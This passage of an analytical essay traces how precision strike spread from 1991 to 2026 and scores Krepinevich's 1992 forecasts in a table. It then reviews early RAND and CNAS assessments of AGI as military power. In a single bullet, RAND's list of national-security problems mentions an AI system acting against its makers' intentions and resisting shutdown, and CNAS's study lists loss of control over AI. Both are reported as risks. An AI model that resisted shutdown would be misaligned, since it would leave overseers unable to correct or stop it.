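Watts completed his review in 2010, and CSBA (2011) released a public version in June 2011 as *The Maturing Revolution in Military Affairs*. He was a sympathetic reviewer, because he had worked for Marshall and CSBA was Krepinevich's think tank. His criticisms therefore deserve more weight than his praise.

He found that the United States had made great progress with weapons. No other country could deliver non-nuclear precision weapons across the world within hours or a few days. In 2007 Watts had suggested that one reason was that only the United States had been able to keep paying for worldwide satellite navigation of that quality. Other armies were finding the American network much harder to copy than German tank divisions had been during the Second World War.

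Organisation had changed much less. American forces had mostly used guided weapons in traditional units to make familiar ways of fighting more efficient. By Krepinevich's definition, the revolution was therefore still incomplete eighteen years after his assessment.

The services had not even adopted all the weapons available to them. More than 25 years after the first stealth fighter entered service, stealthy aircraft were on course to make up less than 8 per cent of the Air Force's fighters and bombers. By 2005 DARPA and the Air Force had developed a small robotic weapon that could loiter over an area and find its own targets, including mobile missile launchers. Senior airmen were uneasy about autonomous weapons, and the Air Force dropped the weapon. The Army kept the technology in its own programme, which it ended in April 2010.

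Watts thought the services had changed so little because they had not needed to. Their opponents had no comparable weapons and could do little to interfere with American satellites, although nearly 44 per cent of the guided weapons in the 2003 air campaign relied on satellite or inertial navigation. He compared the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan to Germany's invasion of Poland in 1939, another victory over a weaker opponent. Krepinevich had compared the Gulf War to a battle of 1917. Together, the two comparisons suggest that the United States had advanced from the equivalent of 1917 to that of 1939, but that there had still been no equivalent of Germany's defeat of France in 1940.

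The same record could also support Biddle, because the services may have kept their old methods since those methods still worked. Only a war between two capable opponents with guided weapons could settle the matter. Biddle's theory implied that if both sides were skilled, the new weapons might not change the outcome much. Watts expected much greater changes. He thought aircraft carriers might no longer survive within reach of the enemy's missiles, and that ports, bases and massed ground forces would become highly vulnerable. He also reported a suggestion by the defence analyst John Stillion that such a war might resemble 1914, when the methods that had won Germany quick victories up to 1871, against opponents who had not mastered industrial warfare, produced a stalemate against opponents who had.

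Watts's best guess was that American forces would have to adapt within 15 to 20 years, or by about 2025 to 2030. Krepinevich's shortest estimate had put the end of the whole transition between 2002 and 2012. Watts noted that nobody had tested the new ways of fighting in a major war between capable adversaries. His answer to how far warfare would change by 2050 was "it depends", but he was confident that the American near-monopoly was ending, mainly because of China's missile forces. Mahnken (2011), in *Weapons*, agreed that precision weapons had given the United States an advantage for twenty years and that other countries and armed groups were now acquiring them.

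## 2011–2026: The spread of precision strike, and the assessment checked claim by claim

In August 1993 Marshall speculated that long-range precision strike might become "the dominant operational approach". According to CSBA's *Precision Strike*, many American observers assumed that other countries would copy it quickly, and war games of the period often featured long-distance duels between two forces with this capability. Watts wrote in 2013 that no such duel had taken place and that long-range precision strike was still virtually an American monopoly.

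The expectation had been reasonable, and it was unusual for two decades to pass without a serious imitator. Scholars of international relations argue that competition pushes states to copy whichever military is most successful, and there are many examples. Britain invented carrier aviation during the First World War, but the United States and Japan had overtaken it by the late 1930s. The American monopoly on atomic weapons lasted four years. German armour overran Poland in 1939, and by 1943 Soviet armour was fighting it to a standstill.

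### Why imitation was slow

Watts called a strike "long-range," regardless of distance, if the attacker needed a network that could find a target and direct a weapon to it almost immediately. By this rule, the stealth aircraft that bombed a Baghdad telephone exchange on the first night of the 1991 war made a short-range strike, because planners already knew where the building was and the pilot found it with the aircraft's own equipment. A Reaper drone that drops the same kind of bomb on a Taliban leader makes a long-range strike, because its crew is in Nevada and controls it by satellite.

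The American monopoly was in strikes of the second kind, and Watts gave two reasons for it. The first was that other countries needed them less. The United States had commitments all over the world, and after 2001 it spent years hunting individual terrorists. Russia had little money and could fight in Chechnya and Georgia without such a network. Britain and France had the technical ability but would not pay. Watts cited research predicting that the defence budgets of America's NATO allies would not return to 2 per cent of national income "short of an overt military threat". Most of them did after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, which supports his view that need was a large part of the explanation.

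The other reason was that the networks were very hard to build. A country can hit a port or an air base with an accurate missile and a set of coordinates. To hit something that moves, it has to combine sensors, navigation, communications and weapons, and keep them all working while an enemy interferes. American aircrews had almost no success against Iraq's mobile Scud launchers in 1991, even when a launcher had just revealed its position by firing. American special forces learned to find and strike fleeting targets only after years of practice against al-Qaeda and the Taliban.

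Krepinevich had expected this difficulty in 1992, so the slow spread of precision strike is stronger evidence against the war games than against his assessment. He was less sure about the advantage of being first, because a leader may spend heavily on a breakthrough that followers then copy cheaply.

Nuclear weapons were another way to answer American technology. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Andy Marshall's Century* (2019) describes their spread as a natural response by countries that could not quickly match the American lead. Krepinevich had called them a "poor man's" counter to precision strike. A government that can deter an American attack with a few warheads has less reason to spend decades building a network of satellites and missiles.

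### Cheap weapons spread first

Short-range guided weapons need much less support. In 2013 Watts described a kit the US Army was developing for ordinary artillery shells. It screwed into the nose in place of the fuze, steered the shell by satellite navigation and was meant to cost under $3,000, compared with more than $1 million for a guided cruise missile.

At a range of 30 kilometres, half of all unguided 155-millimetre shells land within 260 metres of the aiming point, while half of those fitted with a guidance kit land within 30 metres. The shell is lethal out to about 50 metres. If the shells scatter around the target in a bell-shaped pattern that is the same in every direction, the chance that one lands within a distance *r* is 1 − 2^(−(r/c)²), where *c* is the radius that contains half of them. For *r* = 50 metres, that gives about 2.5 per cent for an unguided shell and 85 per cent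 for a guided one. On average, a gun crew would need about 40 unguided shells to get a hit, but only one or two guided ones. A less than tenfold improvement in accuracy therefore produces about 34 times as many hits per shell, provided that the crew knows where the target is and nobody jams the satellite signal.

Watts listed ten countries that already made short-range guided weapons, including China, Russia, Israel, India and Iran, and noted that many of these countries were willing to sell them. Russia had restored its satellite navigation system in 2011, and China and Europe were building theirs, so buyers would not have to depend on the American one. He expected the weapons to spread "widely and rapidly during the next decade" and eventually to reach groups such as Hezbollah.

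This was a better kind of forecast than most in the 1992 assessment, because it named a class of weapon, a period and some likely users. It was also easier to make, since the factories existed, the prices were known, and Hezbollah had already hit an Israeli warship with a guided missile in 2006.

That prediction came true within the decade. Watts had observed that American forces had never faced an enemy with such weapons. In January 2020 Iran fired ballistic missiles at the Al Asad air base in Iraq that were accurate enough to wreck individual buildings. Nobody died, but more than a hundred American troops suffered brain injuries. From late 2023 the Houthis, an Iranian-backed armed movement in Yemen, attacked shipping in the Red Sea with drones, cruise missiles and the first anti-ship ballistic missiles used in combat. By July 2025 they had sunk four merchant ships, and many shipping companies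 were sending their vessels around Africa.

In 1992 Krepinevich expected weaker countries to try to close coastal waters and straits with mines and sensors, backed by long-range weapons. The Houthis managed something similar with less than he had supposed necessary, and without being a recognised state. The episode showed how easily such a group could drive away civilian traffic, but not that it could defeat a navy, since American warships shot down most of what the Houthis fired at them.

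### China

China needed precision strike in a way that other countries did not, because its government wanted to be able to take Taiwan. American aircraft carriers and bases in Japan were the main military obstacle. Chinese military theorists had also reached much the same conclusion as Ogarkov. In a 2001 book that Watts quotes, they wrote that high-technology conventional weapons could have a strategic effect similar to that of nuclear weapons, without the political risk of using nuclear weapons.

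By 2013 China's short-range ballistic missiles threatened Taiwan. Watts expected its medium-range missiles to be able to reach American bases across East Asia and, one day, perhaps carriers as far out as Guam. The most discussed weapon was the DF-21D, a ballistic missile designed to hit ships 1,000 kilometres or more from the Chinese coast. China displayed it at a 2015 parade in Beijing, along with the longer-range DF-26.

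Finding the ship is the hard part. Satellites, radars or aircraft must locate a carrier in a large area of ocean, then keep tracking it so that the missile can correct its aim. At 30 knots, the carrier covers about nine kilometres in the ten minutes or so that such a missile might be in flight. Its escorts will try to jam the sensors, decoy the missile or shoot it down. China has launched many surveillance satellites to find and track ships and has completed its own navigation system, but it has never used the whole chain of sensors and missiles in war.

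China also had an easier task than the United States. Krepinevich wrote in 1992 that a power with regional ambitions might only need to deny the United States the use of the sea, air and space, which is much easier than controlling them. He did not connect this point with China, but it explains why the United States could still be the only country able to strike accurately anywhere in the world, as CSBA reported in 2011, while becoming less able to operate near the Chinese coast.

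### Russia and Ukraine

Russia demonstrated its own long-range weapons in October 2015, when its ships in the Caspian Sea fired cruise missiles at targets in Syria. On 24 February 2022, it opened its full-scale invasion of Ukraine with missile strikes on airfields, radars and command posts across the country. This was close to the opening Krepinevich had imagined, in which an attacker strikes the enemy's information and other vital targets all at once.

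Russia's opening strikes failed. Ukraine had moved many of its aircraft and air-defence launchers shortly beforehand, and enough survived to stop Russian pilots from flying freely over the country. Later that year Russia began a long campaign against the electricity grid, but several winters of damage did not make Ukraine surrender. Krepinevich had allowed for this too, writing that in a war between equals, decisive strikes might be impossible if the defender kept enough of its information network to coordinate a defence. But he had also expected whoever struck first to gain a great advantage, and in Ukraine that advantage was small.

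The fighting at the front looks much more like his contest between hiders and finders. By 2025 both armies had enough small drones to watch a belt of ground several kilometres deep on either side of the front line. An operator who saw a vehicle could direct artillery onto it or fly an explosive drone into it within minutes. Soviet planners had wanted an aircraft, a command post and a guided missile for this job, but a Ukrainian crew could do it with a modified commercial drone that cost less than the shell-guidance kit Watts had described. Soldiers responded by moving in very small groups, often on foot, and by covering vehicles with cages and roads with nets. Both sides jammed the radio links between drones and their operators, and then began to fly drones on long fibre-optic cables, which jamming does not affect.

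Ukraine also relied heavily on Starlink, a commercial network of thousands of small satellites. Krepinevich had written that commercial and neutral satellites could become especially important in a future war, and that a country at war might have to decide whether to attack them, the same hard choice Germany faced over neutral shipping in both world wars.

Larger guided weapons also mattered. In the 1991 Gulf War, the US Army's rocket launchers fired more than 9,600 unguided rockets, each scattering over 600 small grenades across a wide area. The Army later equipped the launchers with accurate guided rockets. Ukraine received launchers of this family in 2022 and used the guided rockets against Russian ammunition depots and command posts, forcing Russia to move its depots further back. Russian jamming later made many of Ukraine's satellite-guided weapons much less accurate.

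On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked several air bases deep inside Russia with small drones that its agents had hidden in lorries and driven close to the runways. American officials estimated that the attack destroyed about ten aircraft, including some strategic bombers. The drones had a short range, but their operators controlled them from far away over Russia's mobile phone network, so by Watts's definition this was a long-range strike, like the Reaper's. Watts had thought that few countries could build the network needed for such strikes, but Ukraine was able to use an existing one.

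This war is the best evidence so far on the dispute between Biddle and the supporters of a revolution, because both armies had guided weapons and learned quickly. The slow, costly fighting after the first year fits Biddle's view that new weapons would change little between two skilled forces. It also fits John Stillion's suggestion that such a war might resemble 1914. But precision weapons seem to have changed how soldiers fight more than Biddle's theory implied. A trench with overhead cover protects troops from shells much better than from a drone that can hover outside and fly in through the entrance.

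Carrier aviation, where two rivals both adapted and neither came to dominate, is probably the closest of the four historical patterns Krepinevich described. But neither Russia nor Ukraine was a peer competitor in his sense. A war between the United States and China might go very differently, because it would involve far better sensors and missiles and would be fought mostly at sea and in the air.

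### The wars with Iran

In June 2025 Iran fired more than 500 ballistic missiles at Israel during a twelve-day war. Israeli and American defences stopped most of them. Israel said it had destroyed a large share of Iran's mobile launchers. If so, attackers had become much better at finding such launchers since 1991, when American aircrews failed to do so. The United States joined the war with a strike on Iranian nuclear sites, using manned stealth bombers and submarine-launched cruise missiles. Only the bombers could carry the very heavy bombs that the deepest site required.

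The 2026 war was much larger for the United States. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026). They used AI tools to summarise intelligence, help prioritise targets and plan groups of strikes. Krepinevich had blamed the information overload of 1991 on how headquarters were organised. The Pentagon seems to have dealt with part of the problem by using software to sort information, which is easier than removing layers of command.

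The figure of 13,000 targets shows that the American network could work at a very large scale. It is much weaker evidence of whether the strikes achieved their political purpose, or of how many targets were worth hitting. Iran was also not a peer competitor, so even this war did not test how American forces would fare if an equally capable enemy attacked their satellites, bases and carriers.

### The claims of 1992

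A fair check has to include the claims that admirers seldom quote. In the table, a claim is too vague to score if no likely event could have proved it wrong by 2026.

| Claim in 1992 | What happened by 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The transition would take 10 to 20 years, or longer | American forces had the weapons by 2012 but had kept most of their old organisation; the war in Ukraine brought further large changes after 2022 | Wrong for 10 to 20 years; "or longer" is too vague to score |
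| War would become a contest between hiders and finders | Drones made movement near the front in Ukraine extremely dangerous, and both sides put great effort into concealment and jamming | Right |
| Tanks would move from the centre of land warfare to a supporting role | Tanks remained useful in Iraq's cities; Russia and Ukraine lost thousands of them and by 2025 used them sparingly near the front | Mostly right, but later than he implied |
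| Manned aircraft would lose work to missiles and unmanned aircraft, especially against fixed targets | Drones and missiles took over much of this work in Ukraine, but Russian pilots dropped large numbers of guided glide bombs, and American bombers struck Iran | Partly right |
| Large warships would be easier to find and hit, and carriers would matter less | Ukraine sank the Russian cruiser *Moskva* in 2022 and drove much of the Black Sea Fleet from Crimea; the US Navy still relied on carriers, which no enemy had hit | Right about the danger to some navies; unproven for American carriers |
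| Smaller, more numerous satellites would have to replace large ones in the long term | Starlink proved its value in Ukraine, and the Pentagon began launching its own networks of small satellites while keeping its large ones | Right direction; "long term" is too vague to score |
| Simulation would be one of three central technologies | Armed forces used it widely for training and design, but no war has shown how much it contributed to victory | Too vague to score |
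| Germany and Japan were better placed to compete than China | China became the main challenger; Germany and Japan remained American allies and did not compete | Wrong as a guide to who would compete |
| Hierarchical societies would be at a disadvantage in adapting | China, a one-party state, came closest to matching American precision strike but has not tested its forces in a major war | Too vague to score, though China's progress counts against it |
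| Connecting systems would be harder to copy than any single weapon | The American lead lasted two decades; commercial networks then made simpler versions much easier to build | Right for most of the period |
| Russia would lack the resources to compete for at least a decade | Russia invested little in long-range precision strike during the 1990s | Right |
| The next state in Iraq's position would be more formidable within ten years and probably have nuclear weapons | The United States fought Serbia in 1999, the Taliban in 2001 and a weaker Iraq in 2003; none had nuclear weapons | Wrong |
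| Simultaneous strikes on vital targets could decide a war early | Russia's opening strikes in 2022 failed; the quick American victory over Iraq in 2003 also required an invasion on the ground | Not borne out so far |
| Military capability might grow tenfold or more | Guided weapons needed far fewer shots per target, but he never said what he was measuring | Too vague to score |

Several of these verdicts are debatable. The one on tanks is generous, because Krepinevich was right that they would decline but only partly right about how. In Ukraine, the main causes were mines, artillery and small drones, which both sides had in large numbers. Neither side had the "information gap" that he thought would make long-range fire decisive.

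The verdict on Germany and Japan may seem harsh, because the 1992 assessment ranked countries by capacity, not intentions. Its estimate that China might become a serious competitor within ten to twenty years was also reasonable. But a defence secretary who read the list in 1992 would have had no particular reason to study China first, even though that would have been the most useful thing to do.

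Krepinevich based his claim about hierarchical societies on the Gulf War, where American troops improvised cleverly when their information systems failed. He thought that a culture of initiative would help them again. Russia's rigid command in the first months of the invasion of Ukraine fits the idea, but Russia later adapted well enough to field effective drone units and jam Western weapons. The claim also combines two different abilities, buying and building the new systems and fighting with them once communications break down. A centralised state may do the first well, and China has shown that it can, but nobody knows how well China would do the second.

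He predicted the nature of the change better than its timing or who would take part. His claims about weapons and concealment have mostly held up, at least in direction, but his dates were loose or wrong, and he underestimated both China and how cheap the weapons would be. He did see why cheap weapons might matter. In 1992 he noted that very simple weapons, such as the Stinger anti-aircraft missiles that Afghan fighters used against the Soviet Union, would let less skilled countries compete. He suggested that the United States might deliberately keep some of its systems difficult to use. He thought the problem would probably be unimportant because so many systems had to be connected, and he was right for about twenty years.

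### What one success can prove

When CSBA published the assessment in 2002, Krepinevich explained that it was perhaps the office's best-known study and had "held up well over time". That judgement came from Marshall's foreword. CSBA therefore published it partly because the people who had made it thought it a success.

People outside the government could not check most of the office's other assessments this way. Michael Desch, the political scientist who reviewed Marshall's biography for The National Interest, wrote in December 2014 that only this one of the office's roughly 25 net assessments had been declassified. According to a Washington Free Beacon review of the same book, its two authors had both worked for Marshall, but much of the material they clearly wanted to cite was still classified.

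Selection of this kind can make luck look like skill. Suppose that each of 25 studies contained one bold forecast with a 10 per cent chance of coming true by luck. The chance of at least one coming true is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93 per cent. The real number of comparable forecasts was probably much smaller, because most of the office's Cold War studies compared existing forces rather than describing a new kind of war. With five such forecasts, the chance falls to 41 per cent, which makes luck a less convincing explanation but still a possible one. The 1992 assessment also contained many claims, and several were right for reasons that Krepinevich had explained in advance, which is less likely to happen by luck than a single bold forecast coming true.

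Hindsight is another problem, because people who know how events turned out tend to find forecasts of them in older texts. Krepinevich, for example, wrote of "brilliant" munitions that could loiter over an area until a sensor gave them a target, which will remind a reader in 2026 of the drones over Ukraine. But Krepinevich expected a leading power to use such weapons after winning control of the air, and in Ukraine both sides used them because neither had won it. Anyone who searches 50 pages for sentences that fit the present will find some, and will probably overlook the passages about Germany and Japan.

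Marshall's wider record is disputed even where it can be examined. Air & Space Forces Magazine's obituary credited him with foreseeing that the Cold War would bankrupt the Soviet Union. RSIS's *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment* (2025), a commentary from a school of international studies in Singapore, credits the office with exposing Soviet weaknesses, shaping the American response to China, and promoting the revolution in military affairs. It also mentions Air-Sea Battle, a plan for the Navy and Air Force to fight together against an enemy that tries to keep them at a distance.

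Desch disputes much of this. Marshall's admirers say that he saw, better than the CIA did, how heavily military spending weighed on the Soviet economy. Desch replies that Marshall consistently and wrongly thought the Soviet Union was using its resources more efficiently than the United States, and that by the mid-1970s the CIA itself had stopped expecting the Soviet Union to become the world's leading economy. In a 1972 report Marshall described the superpower competition as "endless" for planning purposes, though it ended within twenty years. A planner can sensibly prepare for a long contest without predicting one, but the description fits poorly with the claim that Marshall foresaw the Soviet collapse.

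Desch also argues that many other strategists saw the rise of China without net assessments. He regards China's strategy as the kind weaker powers have always used against stronger ones, not as an example of the mature revolution Marshall had in mind. He also thinks Marshall's preoccupation with China and military technology led him to neglect terrorism before the 11 September 2001 attacks. Watts says nobody could have predicted those attacks. That may be true of the particular plot, but Krepinevich had listed terrorism among the Streetfighter State's methods nine years earlier, so the office can't have thought the general threat unimaginable.

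Jeffrey Lewis, a specialist in nuclear weapons and arms control, was more dismissive as Marshall's retirement approached. *Yoda Has Left the Building*, a Veterans for Peace Gainesville post recommending Lewis's article of the same name, quotes the article's summary line that Marshall "hasn't had a new idea since the 1970s". This criticism partly applies to the 1992 assessment, whose central idea came from Soviet writings that ONA had noticed in the 1970s. But it is a criticism of Marshall's originality more than of his accuracy, and an office can be useful by holding on to a good old idea when others ignore it.

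Some of the favourable evidence comes from people with a stake in the answer. Desch reports that CSBA, where both of Marshall's biographers worked, received almost $3 million a year from ONA, about 40 per cent of its budget. This does not make their facts wrong, and Watts was often critical, but few of the people who knew the office's work well enough to judge it were independent of it. Desch is not neutral either, since he plainly disliked Marshall's hawkish views on nuclear war and the Soviet Union. He found that the memoirs of the defence secretaries Marshall had served mention him only twice, briefly in Harold Brown's and admiringly in Donald Rumsfeld's.

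Marshall's defenders reply that critics judge him by the wrong standard. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute essay, he considered predictions a dangerous foundation for national security. A speaker quoted in the obituary *Andrew Marshall, Pentagon's gnomic Yoda of long-range planning, dies at 97* distinguished predictions from forecasting and said Marshall "was about strategic forecasting". On this view, his job was to show officials which changes were possible and which questions to ask, so a missed event does not prove he did it badly.

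This is a fair description of what net assessment was supposed to do, and it answers the complaint that he failed to predict a particular attack. But his admirers can't use it only when he was wrong. If they count the Soviet collapse and the rise of China as successes, they also have to count the neglect of terrorism and the ranking of Germany and Japan as failures. If they count none of these because he was not making predictions, the case for the office must rest on whether officials made better decisions after reading its work. There is little public evidence that they did, at least for the 1990s.

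One success can therefore show that, at least once, a small office described the direction of a large military change well before most officers accepted it. How often the office managed this, and whether another group with the same access would have done worse, remain unknown. To find out, someone would have to list the dated forecasts in all the office's assessments and compare them with what the CIA and the services were saying at the time. In 2014, Desch called for a systematic review of the office's work. Most of the record such a review would need was still secret when Hegseth ordered the office closed in 2025 and when the Pentagon later restored it with a smaller budget.

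## 2025–2026: The first assessments of AGI as a change in military power

On 13 March 2025, Hegseth signed the order closing ONA. Twelve days later Jim Mitre, who directs RAND's work on emerging risks, told a Senate subcommittee that American officials should take AGI seriously and plan for it. Outside analysts had begun to treat AGI as a military question while the Pentagon was losing the office that had assessed precision weapons.

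### What became of the office

Hegseth's order moved ONA's civilian staff to other "mission critical positions" and sent its officers back to their services, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishes’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists*. It also ended the office's contracts for outside research. Five weeks earlier, Senator Chuck Grassley, who suspected ONA of wasting money, had asked Hegseth whether it was still needed and what net assessments it had produced since 2007. In an article for CNAS, Krepinevich called for the closure to be "urgently revisited". A Pentagon spokesman promised to rebuild the office "in alignment with the department's strategic priorities", Bertuca (2025) reported in *Hegseth to restructure Office of Net Assessment*. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser noted that the spokesman did not explain how the office's work would change.

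Accounts of what happened next seem to conflict. The Washington Post reported in October 2025 that Hegseth had restored the office but downgraded it. In June 2026, the Department of Defense (2026) updated its list of key officials since 1947, which places the director of net assessment under "Former and Disestablished Positions". The department wrote that Hegseth had abolished both the office and the director's post, and it named no successor. It kept the entry in the same place in its August edition (Department of Defense, 2026).

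Both accounts could be right if the restored office has a lower rank. The list covers senior posts, and its compilers call it "not comprehensive". Before 2025 the director was a principal staff assistant, who advised the secretary and deputy secretary directly. The same chapter of the list includes another principal staff assistant, responsible for privacy and civil liberties, whose post Hegseth demoted in October 2025. A post can therefore appear in that chapter because it lost its rank. ONA most likely exists in 2026 as a smaller office without the old director's post. The compilers say that Hegseth abolished the office itself, which counts against this, but they may have recorded the March order and never added what followed.

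If this reading is correct, the loss of rank may matter more than the smaller budget. ONA never cost much by Pentagon standards, but its influence depended on direct access to the secretary of defense.

### RAND's five problems

Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, asked the senators to imagine that an AI company announced a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 per cent of human ones. What would the government do? He did not estimate when this might happen. He argued that AGI was plausible, and its consequences large enough to justify preparing for it. With Joel Predd, a colleague at RAND, he had sorted those consequences into five problems in a paper published that February:

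- One country might suddenly acquire a "wonder weapon". Mitre's example was a cyberattack so thorough that the victim could not strike back in the same way.
- The balance of power might shift more broadly as armed forces adopted AGI on a large scale.
- People without expertise might get step-by-step help with making dangerous weapons. Knowing how to build such a weapon is much easier than building it, but AI agents might help with some of the building too.
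- An AI system might act independently, against the intentions of the people who made it, and resist being switched off.
- The race to build AGI might itself cause a war. A government that believed its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage might attack first, even if the belief was wrong.

Mitre offered the list for judging whether the Pentagon's next National Defense Strategy had covered the subject. NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), a summary of his research, reports his later warning that progress on one problem could make another worse. For example, if a government speeds up its own programme because it fears a rival's wonder weapon, the rival has a reason to speed up too.

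The wonder weapon and the broad shift have very different implications for reusing the 1992 theory. A wonder weapon would work more or less as soon as somebody had it, as the atomic bomb did, while a broad shift would reward whichever armed forces adapted best, as blitzkrieg did. Mitre cited the political scientist Michael Horowitz's history of military innovation for the view that being able to adopt a technology matters more than being the first to invent it. Krepinevich had drawn much the same lesson from the French tanks of 1940. But Mitre kept the wonder weapon on his list, and if one did emerge, a planner who had prepared only for the slower change would be badly exposed.

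### Four contests in future warfare

In his testimony, Mitre mentioned three "building blocks" of military competition that AGI might affect, including the contest between hiders and finders. Ten months later, RAND published a full report on such building blocks. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026) examines quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and attack against defence in cyberspace. It considers advances in AI generally, so its argument does not depend on a definition of AGI. Burdette and six co-authors called it a "preliminary assessment", the phrase Krepinevich had used in his subtitle.

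Their main conclusion was that the American military should look for ways to use AI that exploit mass, deception, mission command and cyber resilience. (Under mission command, a commander sets the aim and lets subordinates decide how to achieve it.) They thought this might require American forces to change important parts of how they operate. American forces will probably find the recommendation about mass the hardest to accept, because they have spent decades buying small numbers of very expensive weapons.

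The case for mass rests partly on arithmetic. ScienceBlog's *The next war will be won by whoever has the most expendable robots* describes an example from the report in which 950 cheap drones defeat a smaller number of better ones, according to a mathematical model from the time of the First World War. This is presumably the model that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published in 1916. Suppose that every drone can shoot at any enemy drone. If there are *A* drones on one side and *B* on the other, and each destroys enemies at a rate *a* or *b*, then

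d*A*/d*t* = −*bB* and d*B*/d*t* = −*aA*,

so *aA*² − *bB*² stays constant throughout the battle. The side with the larger product of effectiveness and *squared* numbers wins. Against 950 cheap drones, a side with 475 better ones would need each of them to be more than four times as effective. If they were only three times as effective, the cheap drones would destroy them all and still have 475 left.

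But the result depends on the assumption that every drone can find a target. If the drones have to search for one another, or fire blindly into an area, Lanchester's other equation applies, and a force's strength is its effectiveness multiplied by the unsquared number of drones. The 475 better drones then score 1,425 against 950, and they win. So we can't tell whether quantity beats quality until we know how well each side can hide from and find the other. ScienceBlog writes that the cheap swarm wins "every time", but the model has no element of chance, so the same inputs always produce the same result.

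Breaking war into separate contests makes the argument easier to check than a general claim about revolution, because forecasts about cyber defence and drones, for example, can be judged separately. Some of the conclusions fit the war in Ukraine, where cheap drones and concealment already mattered a great deal without AGI. This makes them more believable but less impressive as forecasts. The experts on ONA's panels were in a similar position in 1991, when they had just seen Iraq defeated with precision weapons.

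### A study of two countries

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026) is the closest of the three studies to a net assessment, because it examines how AGI would affect the rivalry between two particular countries, the United States and China. CNAS made no judgement about whether or when AGI would arrive. It assumed that AGI existed or was imminent and inferred the consequences from the history of the rivalry and of international relations, a method it called "informed speculation".

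CNAS identified five ways in which AGI might change the balance of power: faster economic growth, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, a large-scale loss of control over AI, and the political effects of all this. Only the third is directly military. CNAS also argued that building AGI would not automatically make a country dominant. The government would have to find valuable tasks that AGI could do more cheaply than the alternatives, and some attempts would fail. This resembles Krepinevich's argument that technology alone doesn't make a revolution, but it also covers the economy.

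CNAS considered four interpretations of what China was doing and concluded that the truth was a "messy and still-developing mix" of them. AGI was becoming a higher priority for the Chinese government, but it did not guide Chinese AI research as it did Silicon Valley's, and perhaps never would. Even so, if Horowitz is right about adoption, China could gain more by putting less capable AI into many military units than the United States would by building AGI and leaving most of its forces unchanged.

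CNAS then examined the choices each government would face in four phases: when both were pursuing AGI, when one was about to get it, when only one had it, and when both did. It admitted that the phases might blur if AGI arrived gradually or if nobody could observe its arrival. This is a serious difficulty because the most dangerous decision, whether to stop a rival by sabotage or force, would presumably come when the rival was about to succeed, and that may be the hardest phase to recognise. One of CNAS's nine recommendations was therefore to develop a technically sophisticated way to track what goes into AGI and how well the leading systems perform.

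CNAS also recommended that the United States open diplomatic channels with China about AI, and that it prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China built it first. CNAS wrote that officials would have to manage the tension between rivalry and coordination because they could not eliminate it. Trump and Xi Jinping had already discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for more talks.

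### How the new studies differ from that of 1992

Krepinevich began by asking whether a revolution was under way, but none of the three newer studies made that its central question. Mitre argued that AGI was plausible enough to plan for, Burdette and colleagues examined what AI might do to particular contests, and CNAS assumed AGI from the start. Their approach avoids a long argument about dates, as CSBA's designers did when they left the year out of their war games in 2001. But it also leaves officials without an estimate of timing. A navy deciding whether to order a ship that will serve for forty years needs some idea of when the ship might become obsolete, and Krepinevich at least gave a loose range.

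Krepinevich compared armed forces that had adapted to new technology with others that had not, and could point to who had won. Analysts of AGI have no earlier case to study, so they had to rely more on reasoning about parts of the problem. RAND has also used games, the Day After AGI exercises, in which players simulate a meeting of the president's senior security advisers and recommend how the government should respond. ONA's games in the 1990s mostly explored how American troops might fight in about thirty years, whereas RAND's players have to make decisions in a situation for which officials may have had little time to prepare.

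The readers have changed as well. ONA wrote for the secretary of defense, and the public waited ten years for a full edition of the 1992 assessment. RAND and CNAS published their studies immediately, so critics can examine them while they still matter, but no official has to read them. Outsiders can also be blunter. Krepinevich hedged his suggestions to senior officials, while CNAS openly advised the government to prepare to steal another country's technology.

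The overlap among the three studies is weaker evidence than it looks. Two of them came from RAND, and the later one developed an idea already in the earlier one. Hiding and finding was also a central theme of Krepinevich's assessment more than thirty years earlier. Analysts trained in the same tradition would probably look for the same contests whether or not those contests turned out to be the important ones.

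### The four elements in December 2026

Krepinevich's four elements (technology, military systems, operational concepts and organisation) give a more direct way to judge how far the change has gone.

The technology is present. AI models can often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved famous problems in mathematics. Whether the best models already count as AGI depends on the definition, but Krepinevich's test does not require AGI. He treated the transistor as the start of the previous revolution's technology, which he dated to about 1950.

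Military systems are partly in place. The United States went beyond experiments in 2026 when it used AI in a large war to help plan strikes on Iran. But the missiles and aircraft that carried out the strikes were mostly of familiar kinds, and people had done the same planning before, more slowly. A system built around an AI that could replace a whole headquarters staff, for example, is still a forecast.

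Most new operational concepts are still only suggestions. Burdette and colleagues wrote that researchers were only beginning to understand how AI would change the way armed forces fight, and advised the military to "look for ways" to use it. In Iran, the Americans used AI to carry out more of the kinds of strikes they already knew how to plan. In 2010, Watts had found the same pattern with guided weapons. Ukraine and Russia did develop new tactics around small drones, but human pilots flew most of them, so those tactics are better evidence of the effects of cheap drones than of AI.

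In the United States, organisation has changed least. Breaking Defense reported that Hegseth put more of the Pentagon's innovation offices under its chief technology officer, Emil Michael, and replaced three overlapping oversight bodies with a single "Action Group". These changes may help the Pentagon buy technology faster, but they do not create what Krepinevich meant by organisation, which was new kinds of fighting units and careers for officers who specialise in them.

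By this test, AI in December 2026 is at most a military revolution in its early stages. In one respect it resembles precision strike around 1991, when the technology and some of the systems were ready and armed forces had just used them in a one-sided war. But Krepinevich could already point to the Soviet reconnaissance-strike complex as a developed concept for fighting with precision weapons, and no concept for fighting with AI is as developed.

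The test could also give the wrong answer. Blitzkrieg would have passed it, but the atomic bomb might have passed only after a delay, because the bomb changed the military balance in 1945 before anybody had reorganised an army around it. If AGI produced the kind of cyberattack that Mitre described, a government could lose its communications while two of the test's elements were still missing.

### Zweibelson's case against the old frameworks

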